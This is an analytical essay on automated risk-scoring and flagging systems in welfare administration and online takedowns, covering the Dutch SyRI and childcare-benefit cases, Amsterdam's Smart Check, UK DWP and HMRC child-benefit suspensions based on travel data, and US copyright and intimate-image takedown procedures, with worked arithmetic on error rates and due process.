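Robodebt and MiDAS could turn a data match into a debt or a fraud finding if the person did not reply. Many agencies use software more cautiously, to rank claims by risk so that staff can check the ones at the top. An official looks at the file before taking any measure, so the ranking itself formally decides nothing. Rights to notice, reasons and appeal usually apply to the official's later decision, so people may never learn that software selected them.

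### The case for waiting until the decision, and the case against

An agency with more claims than its staff can check has to choose which ones to investigate, and no one has a right to be exempt from checks. A hearing on whether to open a check would take up time needed for the check itself. A competent check clears people who were wrongly flagged before they lose money. Those who do lose money can dispute the evidence against them, which matters more to their case than the risk score that prompted the check.

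Early notice can also defeat an investigation. A claimant with an undeclared partner could move the partner's belongings out before a visit, and a published savings threshold shows people how much they can safely hide. An official of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) told a parliamentary committee that publishing too much about its models could help fraudsters, according to The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*.

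The argument for secrecy is strong for thresholds and for factors that people can manipulate, but much weaker for age or nationality, which a fraudster can't change to avoid a flag. Publishing how often the software wrongly flags women would give a fraudster almost no help in avoiding detection. Telling people about a check after it has ended cannot help anyone hide evidence from it, although an organised gang might learn something from many such notices.

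The best argument for rights at selection is that appeals can fail to reveal unfair selection. Suppose two groups have 10,000 claimants each, and 10% of the claims in each group contain an overpayment. The software selects 20% of the first group and 5% of the second for a check, and within each group it is no better than chance at picking out claims with overpayments. Staff then find 200 overpayments in the first group and 50 in the second. All 250 debts are correct, so every appeal fails. Yet members of the first group are four times as likely to have to repay, and 1,800 of them were checked despite having no overpayment, compared with 450 in the second.

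The imbalance can also reinforce itself. If the agency trains its next model on overpayments found per claimant, the first group looks four times as risky (2% against 0.5%). Dividing by the number of people checked instead gives the true rate, 10% for both groups, but an agency will do this only if it looks for the problem. Gilman (2026) argues in *Code and Consequences* that individual hearings, though vital, cannot deal with systemic harm and are close to useless while claimants cannot examine the software.

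### SyRI and the right to private life

SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) was a Dutch government system for detecting possible benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (The Hague District Court, 2020) lists seventeen categories of data that the legislation allowed the system to link, including work, tax, housing, property, education, pensions, debts, benefits, past fines and whether a person had health insurance.

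A SyRI project had four steps:

1. Two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax administration, asked the social affairs minister for a project and specified the data and the risk model.
2. A processing agency linked the records, replaced names and citizen numbers with codes, and compared the coded records with the model.
3. The agency restored the identities of those whom the model marked as high risk and sent their data to analysts at the labour inspectorate.
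4. The analysts decided who was worth investigating. The minister sent a risk report on each of these people to the bodies that had requested the project, which could use it for two years.

People learned very little about this. The government announced the start of a project in the Government Gazette, and a municipality could send a general letter to a neighbourhood. The minister kept a register of risk reports, and people could ask whether it contained one about them. But nobody had to notify them individually, even after an investigation, so they had no reason to think there was a report to ask about. If the analysts cleared someone, the government destroyed that person's data within four weeks, which protected privacy but also removed the evidence that the person had been wrongly flagged.

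The state also kept the risk models confidential, arguing that people who knew how they worked could adjust their behaviour. The inspectorate had validated only one model, for a "neighbourhood-oriented approach", and projects covered areas such as Schalkwijk in Haarlem and Bloemhof and Hillesluis in Rotterdam. Whether the software examined someone could therefore depend on their address.

Several civil society groups and two authors sued, and a trade union federation joined them. Because they challenged the legislation itself, they did not have to show that SyRI had wrongly flagged a particular person. This was important because most of SyRI's targets did not know they had been targeted.

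Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. A state may interfere with it only if the interference has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society, which requires that it be proportionate to a legitimate aim and that no less intrusive means would do. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and agreed that the state should use new technology to do it. It found that although a risk report had no legal effect of its own, it significantly affected the person's private life, so safeguards had to apply before any decision about benefits.

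In February 2020 the court held that the legislation did not strike a fair balance, because the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable", and declared that the legislation's central provisions had no binding effect. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the claimants. The ruling required a legal framework in which others could verify how the state had weighed fraud control against privacy. A government could probably provide much of that framework without publishing its thresholds. The ruling did not ban risk scoring or give every flagged person a hearing.

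### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The SyRI case did not establish how much harm wrong selections had done. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which was coming to light at the same time, involved a different system and very large losses. Parents receive an allowance towards the cost of childcare and pay the rest themselves. The tax administration's benefits office pays the allowance in advance and settles the amount later.

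From 2013 the office used a risk classification model to score applications, and staff manually checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that these staff received no information about why a score was high. Without that information, a check is harder to finish. A reviewer who knows that the score came from a sudden rise in childcare hours can verify the hours and close the file, but one who knows only that the risk is high may keep looking until they find a problem.

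For years the office held that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of childcare costs were entitled to no allowance, and the country's highest administrative court upheld this reading of the law until October 2019. Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year, the allowance covers €10,000, and a parent can document payments of only €11,800. A proportionate rule would reduce the allowance by about €167. Under the office's rule, the parent had to repay the full €10,000, sixty times as much. The office also classed many parents as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and refused them an ordinary repayment plan.

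The model caused only part of the scandal. Officials also investigated childcare agencies and placed groups of parents who used them under suspicion, and the harsh repayment rule applied however a parent had come to their attention. But the case undermines the assumption that a manual check makes a false flag harmless. For that to be true, the check must be able to clear people, and a minor gap must carry only a small penalty.

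The Dutch Data Protection Authority reported in July 2020 that the office had processed nationality data unlawfully and in a discriminatory way. The model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch national as a risk indicator, although to decide on an allowance the office needed to know whether the applicant was lawfully resident, not whether they were Dutch. The office had also kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, which it did not need. The regulator fined the tax administration €2.75 million in December 2021, eleven months after the government resigned over the scandal.

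The regulator could discover that the system used nationality because it had the power to inspect it. A parent appealing against a demand for €10,000 would have been arguing about invoices rather than about how the system chose whom to investigate.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Another Dutch model, a fraud score in Rotterdam, had biases that disproportionately affected migrant mothers in deprived areas. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that officials could have identified those biases before launch by scrutinising the categories built into the model. From 2021, Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation, and tried to find such problems before launch. Guo and Geiger (2025) reported on the result in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*.

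The developers trained Smart Check on the outcomes of past investigations. It used fifteen characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out gender and nationality. Leaving these out does not guarantee equal treatment, because other characteristics can correlate with them. The city therefore tested how often the model wrongly flagged people in different groups. The first version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. The developers then changed how much different past cases counted in training, which largely removed this gap in tests.

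Even a perfect result on that test would leave room for complaint. Suppose 10% of applications in one group and 5% in another contain a serious error, and a model catches 60% of the errors and wrongly flags 3% of the correct applications in each group. Honest applicants in both groups face the same risk of being flagged, but by the formula for precision given earlier, about 31% of the flags in the first group are false, against 49% in the second. While the underlying error rates differ, a model that catches some errors and makes some false flags can equalise both the risk to honest applicants and the share of flags that are false only by catching a larger share of the errors in one group than in the other. In this example, it could keep the 3% rate and bring both groups to 49% by catching about 28% of the errors in the first group and 60% in the second. Someone therefore has to decide which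 kind of equality matters most. Equal risk for honest applicants seems the better choice when the check itself is a burden.

The city then ran a pilot on live applications in 2023. The bias had changed direction, and the model now wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved investigation. A correction fitted to old files may not hold for new applicants, and reducing a disparity in one characteristic can create one in another. Amsterdam dropped the system, which was still not "fair and effective", according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of the city's finding.

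The failure is good evidence for safeguards at the selection stage, because the tests exposed a bias that individual appeals would probably have missed, and the city acted on it before using the model widely. It is weaker evidence against algorithms in general. Caseworkers also choose whom to investigate, and a city that goes back to relying on them should test their choices in the same way. A right of appeal would not have made the system much more acceptable to the people subject to it either. A study described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* found that a hypothetical right of appeal increased benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly.

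### "Review" and "investigation" in Britain

On 9 October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked the DWP how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, and what proportion had been upheld. He also asked for both figures to be broken down by legally protected characteristics such as age, sex, race and disability. The department replied on 22 October that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the figures (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026).

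Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. In November the permanent secretary of the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), its most senior official, told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee about a limited live test of a model that helps choose which claims to review. Staff will make all the decisions, according to International Business Times UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

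The two statements are compatible if "review" and "investigation" mean different things. In a Targeted Case Review, staff look for "incorrectness", which may or may not result from fraud, as Stevens explained in *DWP's Targeted Case Review* (2024) for the charity Child Poverty Action Group. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) separates fraud, where the department suspects intent, from honest mistakes by claimants and mistakes by officials. Overpayments made up 8.5% of Universal Credit spending in 2025–26, and fraud accounted for 6.8 percentage points of that.

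The difference matters to the claimant because a review does not begin with an accusation. But it can end in a debt, and the DWP told Stevens's readers to expect prosecution or a penalty "where appropriate". A model can therefore choose a claim for review and a member of staff can then pass it to fraud investigators, which the word "directly" in the October answer does not rule out.

The milder label of "review" can also bring fewer protections. An investigator who questions a suspect with a possible prosecution in mind has to caution them first, so the person knows what is at stake. Someone asked for bank statements in a review gets no such warning, even if the statements later support a fraud case.

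An older DWP model shows that a flag can lead to a refusal at the review stage, whether or not an investigation follows. The model flags requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans against future payments. The DWP told the committee that over three years staff reviewed the flagged requests and rejected about 7,000, directly saving less than £5 million. The number of rejections isn't enough to calculate the model's precision, which also depends on how many requests it flagged and how many of the rejections were right. According to Government Transformation's *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud*, the department's own analysis found that the model disproportionately referred older claimants and non-UK nationals.

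### What a review costs the person

The department has a good reason to want a better way to select claims for review. It had reviewed 1.15 million claims by March 2025, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, and hopes to save £13.6 billion by March 2030. But the National Audit Office found that only 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, against the 24% the department had expected. At that rate, for every 100 incorrect claims staff find, they also review 400 people whose claims are correct. A model that doubled the rate to 40% would reduce those 400 to 150.

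This is a strong argument for using a model, but the benefit to honest claimants depends on how the department uses the time saved. If its roughly 6,000 reviewers carry out as many reviews as before, the number of people reviewed whose claims are correct falls by only a quarter, from 80 to 60 in every hundred reviews. A model that looks only for overpayments would also miss people who receive too little. The National Audit Office estimates that official errors caused £1.2 billion of underpayments in 2025–26, and that claimants missed another £3.7 billion because of their own errors.

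Reviews are also harder on some people than on others. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old woman in Bristol who attempted suicide during a review that lasted from August 2024 to July 2025. Her doctor warned the department about the risk. The review ended with a demand for nearly £2,000. An independent examiner later found that the DWP had given her wrong advice about service charges. The DWP began another review less than three months after the first, although it is supposed to wait at least six. It apologised, restarted that review in March 2026, and opened another on 12 November. Later that month the examiner upheld a second complaint, and the department told her she would face no more reviews.

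It is not known whether software selected Jane, but her case shows that a check can do serious harm whatever it finds. It also shows that a rule about selection, the six-month gap, can matter as much as any right at the end of the process. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who had been through a Targeted Case Review, and questions how the scheme could maintain fair process. The interviews can identify problems, but 22 are too few to show how common those problems are.

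Suspending payments before a decision is a greater danger. Stevens, in *Risky business*, describes claimants who went without benefit for months after the DWP had flagged them as a high fraud risk. One MP said that 29 constituents had contacted her about suspended payments. Such a flag is in effect a measure against the claimant, whatever the department calls it. The same problem arose when Britain's tax authority stopped child benefit on the basis of travel data. Claimants cannot appeal against a suspension of Universal Credit. They can only apply for judicial review, a court challenge to its lawfulness. They can bring an ordinary appeal once the DWP has decided on entitlement and then reconsidered its decision.

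The department's assurances about the selection stage are hard to check. It has said that people make the decisions and that it mixes false positives into the cases they see, which should discourage them from assuming that every file is wrong. But according to *'There will always be a human intervention' ... in targeted case reviews*, a thread on an advisers' forum, when advisers obtained the department's data protection assessments for the reviews, one answer about automation was entirely blacked out and all that was left of another was a promise of human intervention. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs the Public Accounts Committee, called for departments to be "upfront and transparent" about machine learning.

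When a review closes, the DWP could tell people that a model helped select them, and it could allow an appeal against any suspension. Neither step would require it to publish its fraud rules. It could also answer Spencer's question for reviews instead of investigations by giving the number of claims the model selected and the share that were incorrect, overall and for each protected group. To make the comparison between groups useful, it would need the same figures for a random sample of claims.

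## Child benefit stopped on travel data in the United Kingdom

In 2025 Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), stopped child benefit for 23,794 claimants because travel records suggested that they had left the country. It asked them to prove that they lived in the UK only after stopping the payments. About 60% of them were entitled to the money. In a 2024 pilot that used the same kind of records, HMRC wrongly suspended payments to a much smaller share of the people flagged, mainly because it checked its own payroll data first. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes both stages and the start of a third, in which claimants have a month to reply before HMRC stops any payment.

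HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. The 2026–27 rate is £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each additional child. Claimants normally have to live in the UK, and payments may stop after eight weeks abroad, according to Revenuebenefits' *HMRC child benefit checks*. HMRC relies on parents to report a move. After a claim for a newborn, it may have no contact with the family until the child turns 16, so a wrong payment can continue for years. HMRC estimates that fraud and error cost £270 million a year, or 2% of spending on the benefit, and unreported moves abroad are among the leading causes.

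### What the travel records left out

HMRC gave the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, a list of claimants. The Home Office compared it with passenger records and returned the names of people who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. The records came mainly from details that airlines collect before a flight. The UK does not collect border-control data when people leave, and its data on arrivals are not on the systems the Home Office uses to share data. In effect, the Home Office counted people as abroad if it had a record of their outward journey but none of their return.

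Several ordinary trips could look like emigration. A parent who cancelled a holiday at the last minute could still appear to have flown. Someone who flew out and came back by ferry or Channel Tunnel train had no recorded return, because HMRC used only flight data in the first two stages. A family from Northern Ireland could fly out of Belfast, land in Dublin on the way back and drive home across an open border. Some records were attached to the wrong person.

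HMRC knew the data were imperfect. The Home Office had advised it that travel records were a starting point for questions and could not establish where someone lived.

### The pilot, the rollout and the restart

In the pilot, experienced staff looked up the people on the Home Office's list in the payroll tax system before anyone contacted them. If the records showed a continuing job in the UK, HMRC dropped the case and kept paying. It suspended benefit for the rest at once and wrote to ask for evidence of residence. The later stages changed this procedure:

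| | Pilot, March–December 2024 | Rollout, August–October 2025 | Restart, from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journeys covered | Flights | Flights | Flights, ferries and Channel Tunnel trains |
| Payroll check before contact | Yes | No | Yes |
| When payment stops | At once | At once | After a month without a reply |
| Questions in the first form | 14 | 73 for travellers to much of Europe | 15 or 18, depending on destination |
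| Enquiries opened | 3,656 | 23,794 | Almost 4,100 by 27 July 2026 |

HMRC dropped the upfront payroll check because of a staffing problem. It had planned to use officials with experience of tax-credit investigations, but they were not available in time, so it brought in temporary staff. Reading payroll records takes some judgement. For example, neither an occupational pension nor a job with an international employer shows that someone lives in Britain. HMRC thought this was too complicated for the temporary staff and moved the check to the end of the enquiry, after the suspension. It told MPs that November that the aim had been to "streamline the process" (Dunton, *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*, 2025).

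HMRC did lack experienced staff, but this didn't force it to suspend payments before checking. By the end of October it had trained the new staff to do a simpler version of the check, and by mid-November this had restored 5,327 people's payments. A simple check that gives claimants the benefit of the doubt is suitable for use before a suspension, because wrongly letting an ineligible person receive payments for longer is less harmful than stopping an eligible family's income.

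HMRC lengthened its letter because the pilot had shown that it needed more information about people who might keep their entitlement under the Withdrawal Agreement, the treaty on Britain's departure from the EU. But it sent the new 14-page letter to everyone whose recorded trip was to the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), whatever their nationality. The letter asked 73 questions, 27 of them about the claimant's partner. Claimants said they also had to find bank statements and medical records at short notice. HMRC had not tested the form. It believes most people in the rollout received it, but could not tell the auditors how many did.

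The third change was unplanned. HMRC searched for absences over the previous 12 months in the pilot but over five years in the rollout, and it noticed the difference only after the rollout had begun. Some of the absences dated from before the child was born. Even a genuine absence four years ago shows at most that HMRC overpaid the family then. It is weak evidence that the family lives abroad now, and so a poor reason to stop this month's payment.

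Staff made the decisions about the letter and the payroll check at a workshop in May 2025. No senior official was responsible for the scheme as a whole, and nobody formally assessed the risks. HMRC told the auditors that its staff, not software, decided to suspend each payment. This gave little protection because, without the payroll check, staff had almost nothing to compare with the travel record.

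### How many matches were right

In the pilot, the payroll check removed 12% of the matches, and HMRC found that 61% of the claimants it then investigated were ineligible. The travel match was therefore correct in about 54% of cases (0.88 × 0.61). In the rollout, it was correct in 38% of cases, while 59% of claimants were eligible and 3% of cases were unresolved in April 2026. An internal HMRC report written during the rollout still predicted about 64%, according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*.

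The auditors say the two stages are hard to compare because HMRC did the payroll check at different points. The pilot's 61% excludes everyone the check had already cleared, while the rollout's enquiries include them. The 54% and 38% figures don't have this problem because they cover every match that HMRC investigated. HMRC attributes the fall to its own later leniency. From autumn 2025, claimants could confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, and the simplified payroll check also favoured them. The auditors agree that the telephone option probably lowered the standard of evidence.

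At the pilot's precision, about 12,800 of the 23,794 matches would have been ineligible, but only 9,010 had been confirmed as ineligible by April. HMRC's explanation, leniency, is plausible, but it would account for the whole gap only if more than a quarter of the 14,156 people HMRC cleared were really ineligible. Searching five years of travel may also have contributed to the gap. The pilot may also have counted some eligible people as ineligible, because HMRC ended the benefit of anyone who did not reply, and some eligible people may have missed the letter or failed to find the right documents.

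In *Child Benefit*, a Treasury minister's answer to a parliamentary question, Tomlinson (2026) gives a different cause for the rollout's problems, saying that removing the payroll check had wrongly brought people into the exercise. This explains why so many eligible people lost their payments, but it can't explain the fall from 54% to 38%, because both figures count the people the check cleared. The last column below shows what would have happened if HMRC had run its simplified check first.

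| For every 1,000 matches | Pilot | Rollout | Rollout with the check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible, payment never stopped | 126 | 0 | 224 |
| Eligible, payment suspended | 337 | 595 | 371 |
| Ineligible, payment suspended | 537 | 379 | 379 |
| Unresolved in April 2026 | 0 | 26 | 26 |

If HMRC had checked payroll records before suspending payments, it would have suspended about as many eligible people as in the pilot, without catching fewer ineligible ones. But payroll records do not cover self-employed people or parents without jobs, so these groups depend more on a chance to respond.

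HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), gave newer figures in a letter to MPs dated 2 September. By 27 July HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 claimants as eligible and 9,300, or 39%, as ineligible, with about 100 cases still open. HMRC's targeting was much less accurate in Northern Ireland, where it had opened 826 enquiries and found 744 of the claimants eligible. There, 10% of the claimants it investigated were ineligible, against about 40% elsewhere.

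An HMRC director told MPs that the pilot may have missed this problem because it probably included only 140 cases from Northern Ireland, according to Dunton's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* (2026). This explanation is not very convincing. If nine in ten of those cases were also false, about 126 claimants were eligible, which would have stood out against an overall rate of 46%. The payroll check and the shorter search period may have weakened the pattern in the pilot, but 140 cases should have been enough to reveal a problem of that size if someone had separated the results by region.

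### Noticing the mistake and putting it right

HMRC's earliest warning was a rise in calls from claimants, from 132 in the week beginning 15 September to 2,156 in the week beginning 13 October. Calls also rose as a share of open enquiries. HMRC realised around the middle of October that it had to act, but it opened 5,240 enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week, and did not stop opening new ones until the end of the month. By February it had handled over 22,500 calls, almost one for every enquiry.

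Once it acted, HMRC corrected many of the errors quickly. It applied the payroll check to every open case, so 5,327 people got their money back without having to prove anything. During Robodebt, Australian officials failed for years to provide this kind of systemic remedy. HMRC also apologised, gave claimants four more weeks to reply and backdated the payments it restored.

Other eligible claimants waited longer. By mid-November, HMRC had finished 76% of the claims it eventually confirmed as eligible, including those cleared by the payroll check, and by the end of December it had finished 93%. Roughly 1,000 eligible families were still waiting for a decision at the new year. HMRC could not tell the auditors the average time people had gone without payment, because it had designed its performance measures around ineligible claims and money saved.

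By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about £63 each. They made up roughly one in 280 of the eligible people whose benefit it had suspended. When the auditors asked about claimants' experience, HMRC pointed to the low total and a low level of complaints. But people had to show financial loss or distress to be compensated, and HMRC said that payments mostly followed complaints. A parent who borrowed money for a few weeks and was relieved when the benefit resumed may never have asked for compensation.

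The results from the first three months made the travel data look far worse than they were. People who still live in Britain tend to reply quickly, so the first cases to close were mostly eligible ones. At the end of November only 8% of closed cases had ended in a finding of ineligibility, but by the end of February the share was 41%. In January Marks told MPs that HMRC had restored payments to 71% of those suspended. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) explains that HMRC later found recording errors in its interim figures. The proportion eligible is now about 61%.

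### What a month's notice costs

HMRC suspended payments first because it wanted to protect public money and because most of the people it investigated in the pilot had turned out to be ineligible. The internal report quoted by The Detail added that a suspension would have the effect of "prompting customers to contact us to confirm their eligibility". This argument has some merit. A letter can lie unopened for weeks, but a parent who relies on the money soon notices that it is missing. Silence after payments stop is therefore better evidence that someone has left the country than silence after a letter alone.

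The restarted scheme keeps much of this advantage. Claimants have at least a month to reply to the first letter. HMRC then suspends the benefit of people who have not replied and gives them another month before deciding whether to end their claims. The suspension still prompts people who missed the letter to reply, while those who answer in time keep their money.

A month's notice costs money because HMRC keeps paying ineligible claimants during that month. Families on child benefit have 1.7 children on average, so a typical payment at 2026–27 rates is about £39.50 a week, or £171 a month. For the 9,300 ineligible claimants in the rollout, a month's notice would have cost about £1.6 million if HMRC recovered none of it. That is less than 3% of the £60 million that HMRC estimates the rollout saved.

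Over the same month, suspending payments first withheld about £2.5 million from the 14,400 eligible claimants. The two sums are not equivalent, because HMRC repaid the eligible families and may never recover money from someone who lives abroad. But a repayment in November does not help a parent buy food in the weeks before it arrives.

The £1.6 million works out at about £110 for each eligible family that notice would have protected. If HMRC had already cleared 5,327 people through the payroll check, notice would have protected fewer families, at about £175 each. Both amounts seem reasonable for sparing a family a sudden loss of income. If the flags were much more accurate, so that 90% of the people who received notice were ineligible, the cost would be over £1,500 for each eligible family, and suspending first would be easier to defend.

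It is too early to say how well the restart works. By 27 July HMRC had closed only about 650 of its new enquiries and found almost half of those claimants ineligible. Marks compares this favourably with the rollout's 39%, but the new enquiries exclude people the payroll check has cleared. Without the 5,327 people cleared that way, the rollout's rate would have been about 51%. So the other improvements in selection have not yet shown a clear effect, although the rate could rise as the slower cases close.

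Marks also expects the scheme to save less than the original estimate of about £350 million over five years. To make up some of the difference, HMRC is considering searching for absences over a longer period, with safeguards against opening enquiries into journeys made before the claim began or investigating someone twice for the same absence.

HMRC had preferred targeted checks to asking every claimant to confirm their eligibility at regular intervals. New Zealand requires regular confirmation for several benefits, which its Ministry of Social Development must now review at least once every 52 weeks. In 2026 staff could not keep up with returned forms, and the ministry suspended some payments even though recipients had supplied what it asked for, according to News Wire's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut* (2026). It later backdated the money but could not say how many people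 had missed payments, because that information was only in their individual files. HMRC could make the same mistake as its caseload grows, unless staff must confirm there is no unread reply before they suspend a payment.

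## Copyright and intimate-image takedowns in the United States

In the welfare cases, a single agency usually issued the alert and acted on it. American copyright law splits these roles between the person who claims to own a work and the website that hosts it. The claimant, or software acting for them, complains to the website, which removes the material before any court has reviewed the complaint. The user who posted it can respond only afterwards. A 2025 law on intimate images also puts removal first, but gives the user no right to respond.

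### Section 512, step by step

Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998, offers websites a bargain. A site that hosts users' material does not have to pay damages for their copyright infringements if it removes the material quickly when an owner complains, and meets some other conditions. Sites are free to ignore complaints, but a site that does so risks losing this protection. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* describes the procedure:

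1. The copyright owner or an agent sends the site a notice. It identifies the work and the material, gives contact details, and states a good-faith belief that nobody authorised the use.
2. The site removes the material "expeditiously". The law sets no number of hours.
3. The site promptly tells the user who posted it.
4. The user can reply with a counter-notice, which states, under penalty of perjury, a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake.
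5. The site passes the counter-notice to the complainant. It must restore the material no sooner than 10 and no later than 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, unless the complainant reports having sued the user.

If a user sends a valid counter-notice, the complainant must go to court to keep the material offline. This is fairer to the user than Robodebt, where people had to disprove the government's estimate. But if the user does not reply, the material can stay offline indefinitely, however weak the complaint.

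The waiting period alone can also decide the outcome. Suppose a site removes a candidate's campaign video two weeks before an election. Even if the candidate replies within the hour, the site cannot restore the video before election day without risking its legal protection. The delay gives the complainant time to prepare a lawsuit, but it applies even when the complainant does not intend to sue.

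Replying to a takedown notice is riskier than sending one. The user must swear under penalty of perjury that they believe the removal was wrong, while the complainant swears only to having authority to act for the owner. The user must also provide a name, address and telephone number and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. An anonymous critic who wants a video restored therefore has to reveal their name and address to the complainant. Not replying is also risky, because sites must have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers, and several unanswered notices may count towards closure.

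### Why false complaints rarely cost anything

A complainant who knowingly misrepresents that material is infringing can be liable for the user's losses and legal fees. In 2007 Universal Music got YouTube to take down Stephanie Lenz's 29-second video of her toddler dancing to a Prince song. She sued, and in *Lenz v. Universal Music* a federal appeals court held in 2015 that copyright owners must consider fair use before they complain. (Fair use is the right to use some copyrighted material without permission, for purposes such as criticism or news reporting.) But the court required only an honest belief that the use was not fair, even an unreasonable one, so a careless complainant is unlikely to be held liable.

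Software makes knowledge even harder to prove, because the person who runs it may never have seen the page it reported. Few users could justify the cost of a lawsuit over a home video that was offline for a few weeks.

Rights holders reported more than five billion web addresses to Google Search in 2025, according to *A DMCA “Bot War”*, an article on the copyright and piracy news site TorrentFreak. One sender, Link-Busters, which works for book publishers, accounted for 3.2 billion of them. Google would need about 29,000 people working eight hours a day, every day of the year, to spend one minute on each address. Google removed about 54% of the addresses. Another 35% were not yet in its index, and it blocked them from appearing later. It took no action on about 3%.

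Complaints sent in huge volumes can still be sound. Link-Busters reports mostly pirate libraries and has a good record. But other senders have reported Wikipedia entries, newspaper articles and government websites. TorrentFreak notes that Google usually catches such errors if the site has a certain audience and reputation, so a little-known site is more likely to be removed by mistake. The 3% figure also excludes any mistakes Google missed.

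### YouTube's Content ID

YouTube handles most copyright disputes through its own system, Content ID, rather than under section 512. Rights holders supply reference recordings, and software compares every upload with them. When it finds a match, it makes a claim and applies the action the rights holder chose in advance: block the video, track its audience or take its advertising revenue. Rights holders chose to take the revenue for more than 90% of claims in 2025.

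An uploader can dispute a claim, but the dispute goes first to the claimant, who has 30 days to answer. If the claimant upholds the claim, the uploader can appeal. To keep the claim after an appeal, the claimant must file a formal removal request under section 512. The uploader can then send a counter-notice, and the claimant must sue or give up. In the early rounds, the claimant therefore judges its own claim, whereas *Goldberg* required an impartial decision-maker.

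TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* gives the latest figures from the company's transparency report:

| Stage | 2025 |
|---|---|
| Content ID claims | 2,502,941,368 |
| Disputes | 12,840,608 (0.51% of claims) |
| Disputes resolved for the uploader | 67.42%, or about 8.7 million |
| Appeals that uploaders won | 75% |
| Claims that reached the point where the claimant had to sue or give up | 10,698 |
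| Claims at that point that led to a lawsuit | Fewer than 1% |

The 67% is not an error rate, even for disputed claims. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* counts a dispute as resolved for the uploader if the claimant releases the claim or lets the 30 days run out, and some of those claimants may have had a good case they didn't bother to defend. It also counts a dispute as resolved for the claimant when the claimant simply insists on the claim.

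### What a dispute rate of 0.51% can tell us

The table's dispute rate would mean that Content ID is wrong at most once in 200 claims only if nearly everyone with a wrong claim disputed it. Suppose that only people with wrong claims dispute them. The same 12.8 million disputes would then mean that about half of the affected uploaders objected if 1% of claims were wrong, or about one in twenty if 10% were wrong.

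There are good reasons not to object. Some uploaders may not know that they can, and many earn nothing from a video and lose nothing when someone else collects the advertising money. Others may fear losing their channel. According to YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims*, a Content ID claim usually affects only the video, but a successful formal removal request brings a copyright strike, and repeated strikes can end a channel. An uploader who pursues a dispute to the end may therefore risk the whole channel for one video's revenue. Leaving YouTube is hardly an option for many video makers because it is "the only game in town", as the digital-rights group EFF puts it.

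Uploaders seem more likely to challenge a copyright claim when they have more to lose. When rights holders had videos taken down through YouTube's ordinary removal form, uploaders challenged 9.9% of the removals, about 19 times the rate for Content ID claims. Some of the difference, though, comes from worse complaints. YouTube's reviewers thought that more than 6% of requests through the form probably made a false claim of ownership, over ten times the rate of attempted abuse in its other copyright tools.

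A direct test is more informative than counting disputes. In *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand private videos to test Content ID. It flagged 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have caught. They blame the wrong flags on "copyright trolls", who claim rights they do not have. Better matching software would not stop these false claims. They blame the imbalance as a whole mainly on YouTube's rules about who may use the system.

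The 45% applies only to uploads that contain nothing a rights holder may claim, so the share of all claims that are wrong could be much lower. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 uploads with music contain something a rights holder may claim. At the error rates from the test, Content ID would make 495 correct claims and 45 false ones, so about 8% of its claims would be false. The researchers chose the test videos, and the error rate on ordinary uploads could be much lower. Even a 2% error rate, however, would mean 50 million wrong claims a year, almost four times the number of disputes.

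### The Take It Down Act

Copyright law does little for someone whose former partner posts an intimate photograph of them. Only the copyright owner, usually the person who took the picture, can send a section 512 notice, so the person pictured can use the procedure for a selfie but probably not for a photograph the partner took.

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI, and gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal procedure. The person shown, or someone acting for them, sends a signed request that identifies the image and briefly states a good-faith belief that it was published without the person's consent. The platform must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.

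| | Section 512 | Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for removal | "Expeditiously" | 48 hours |
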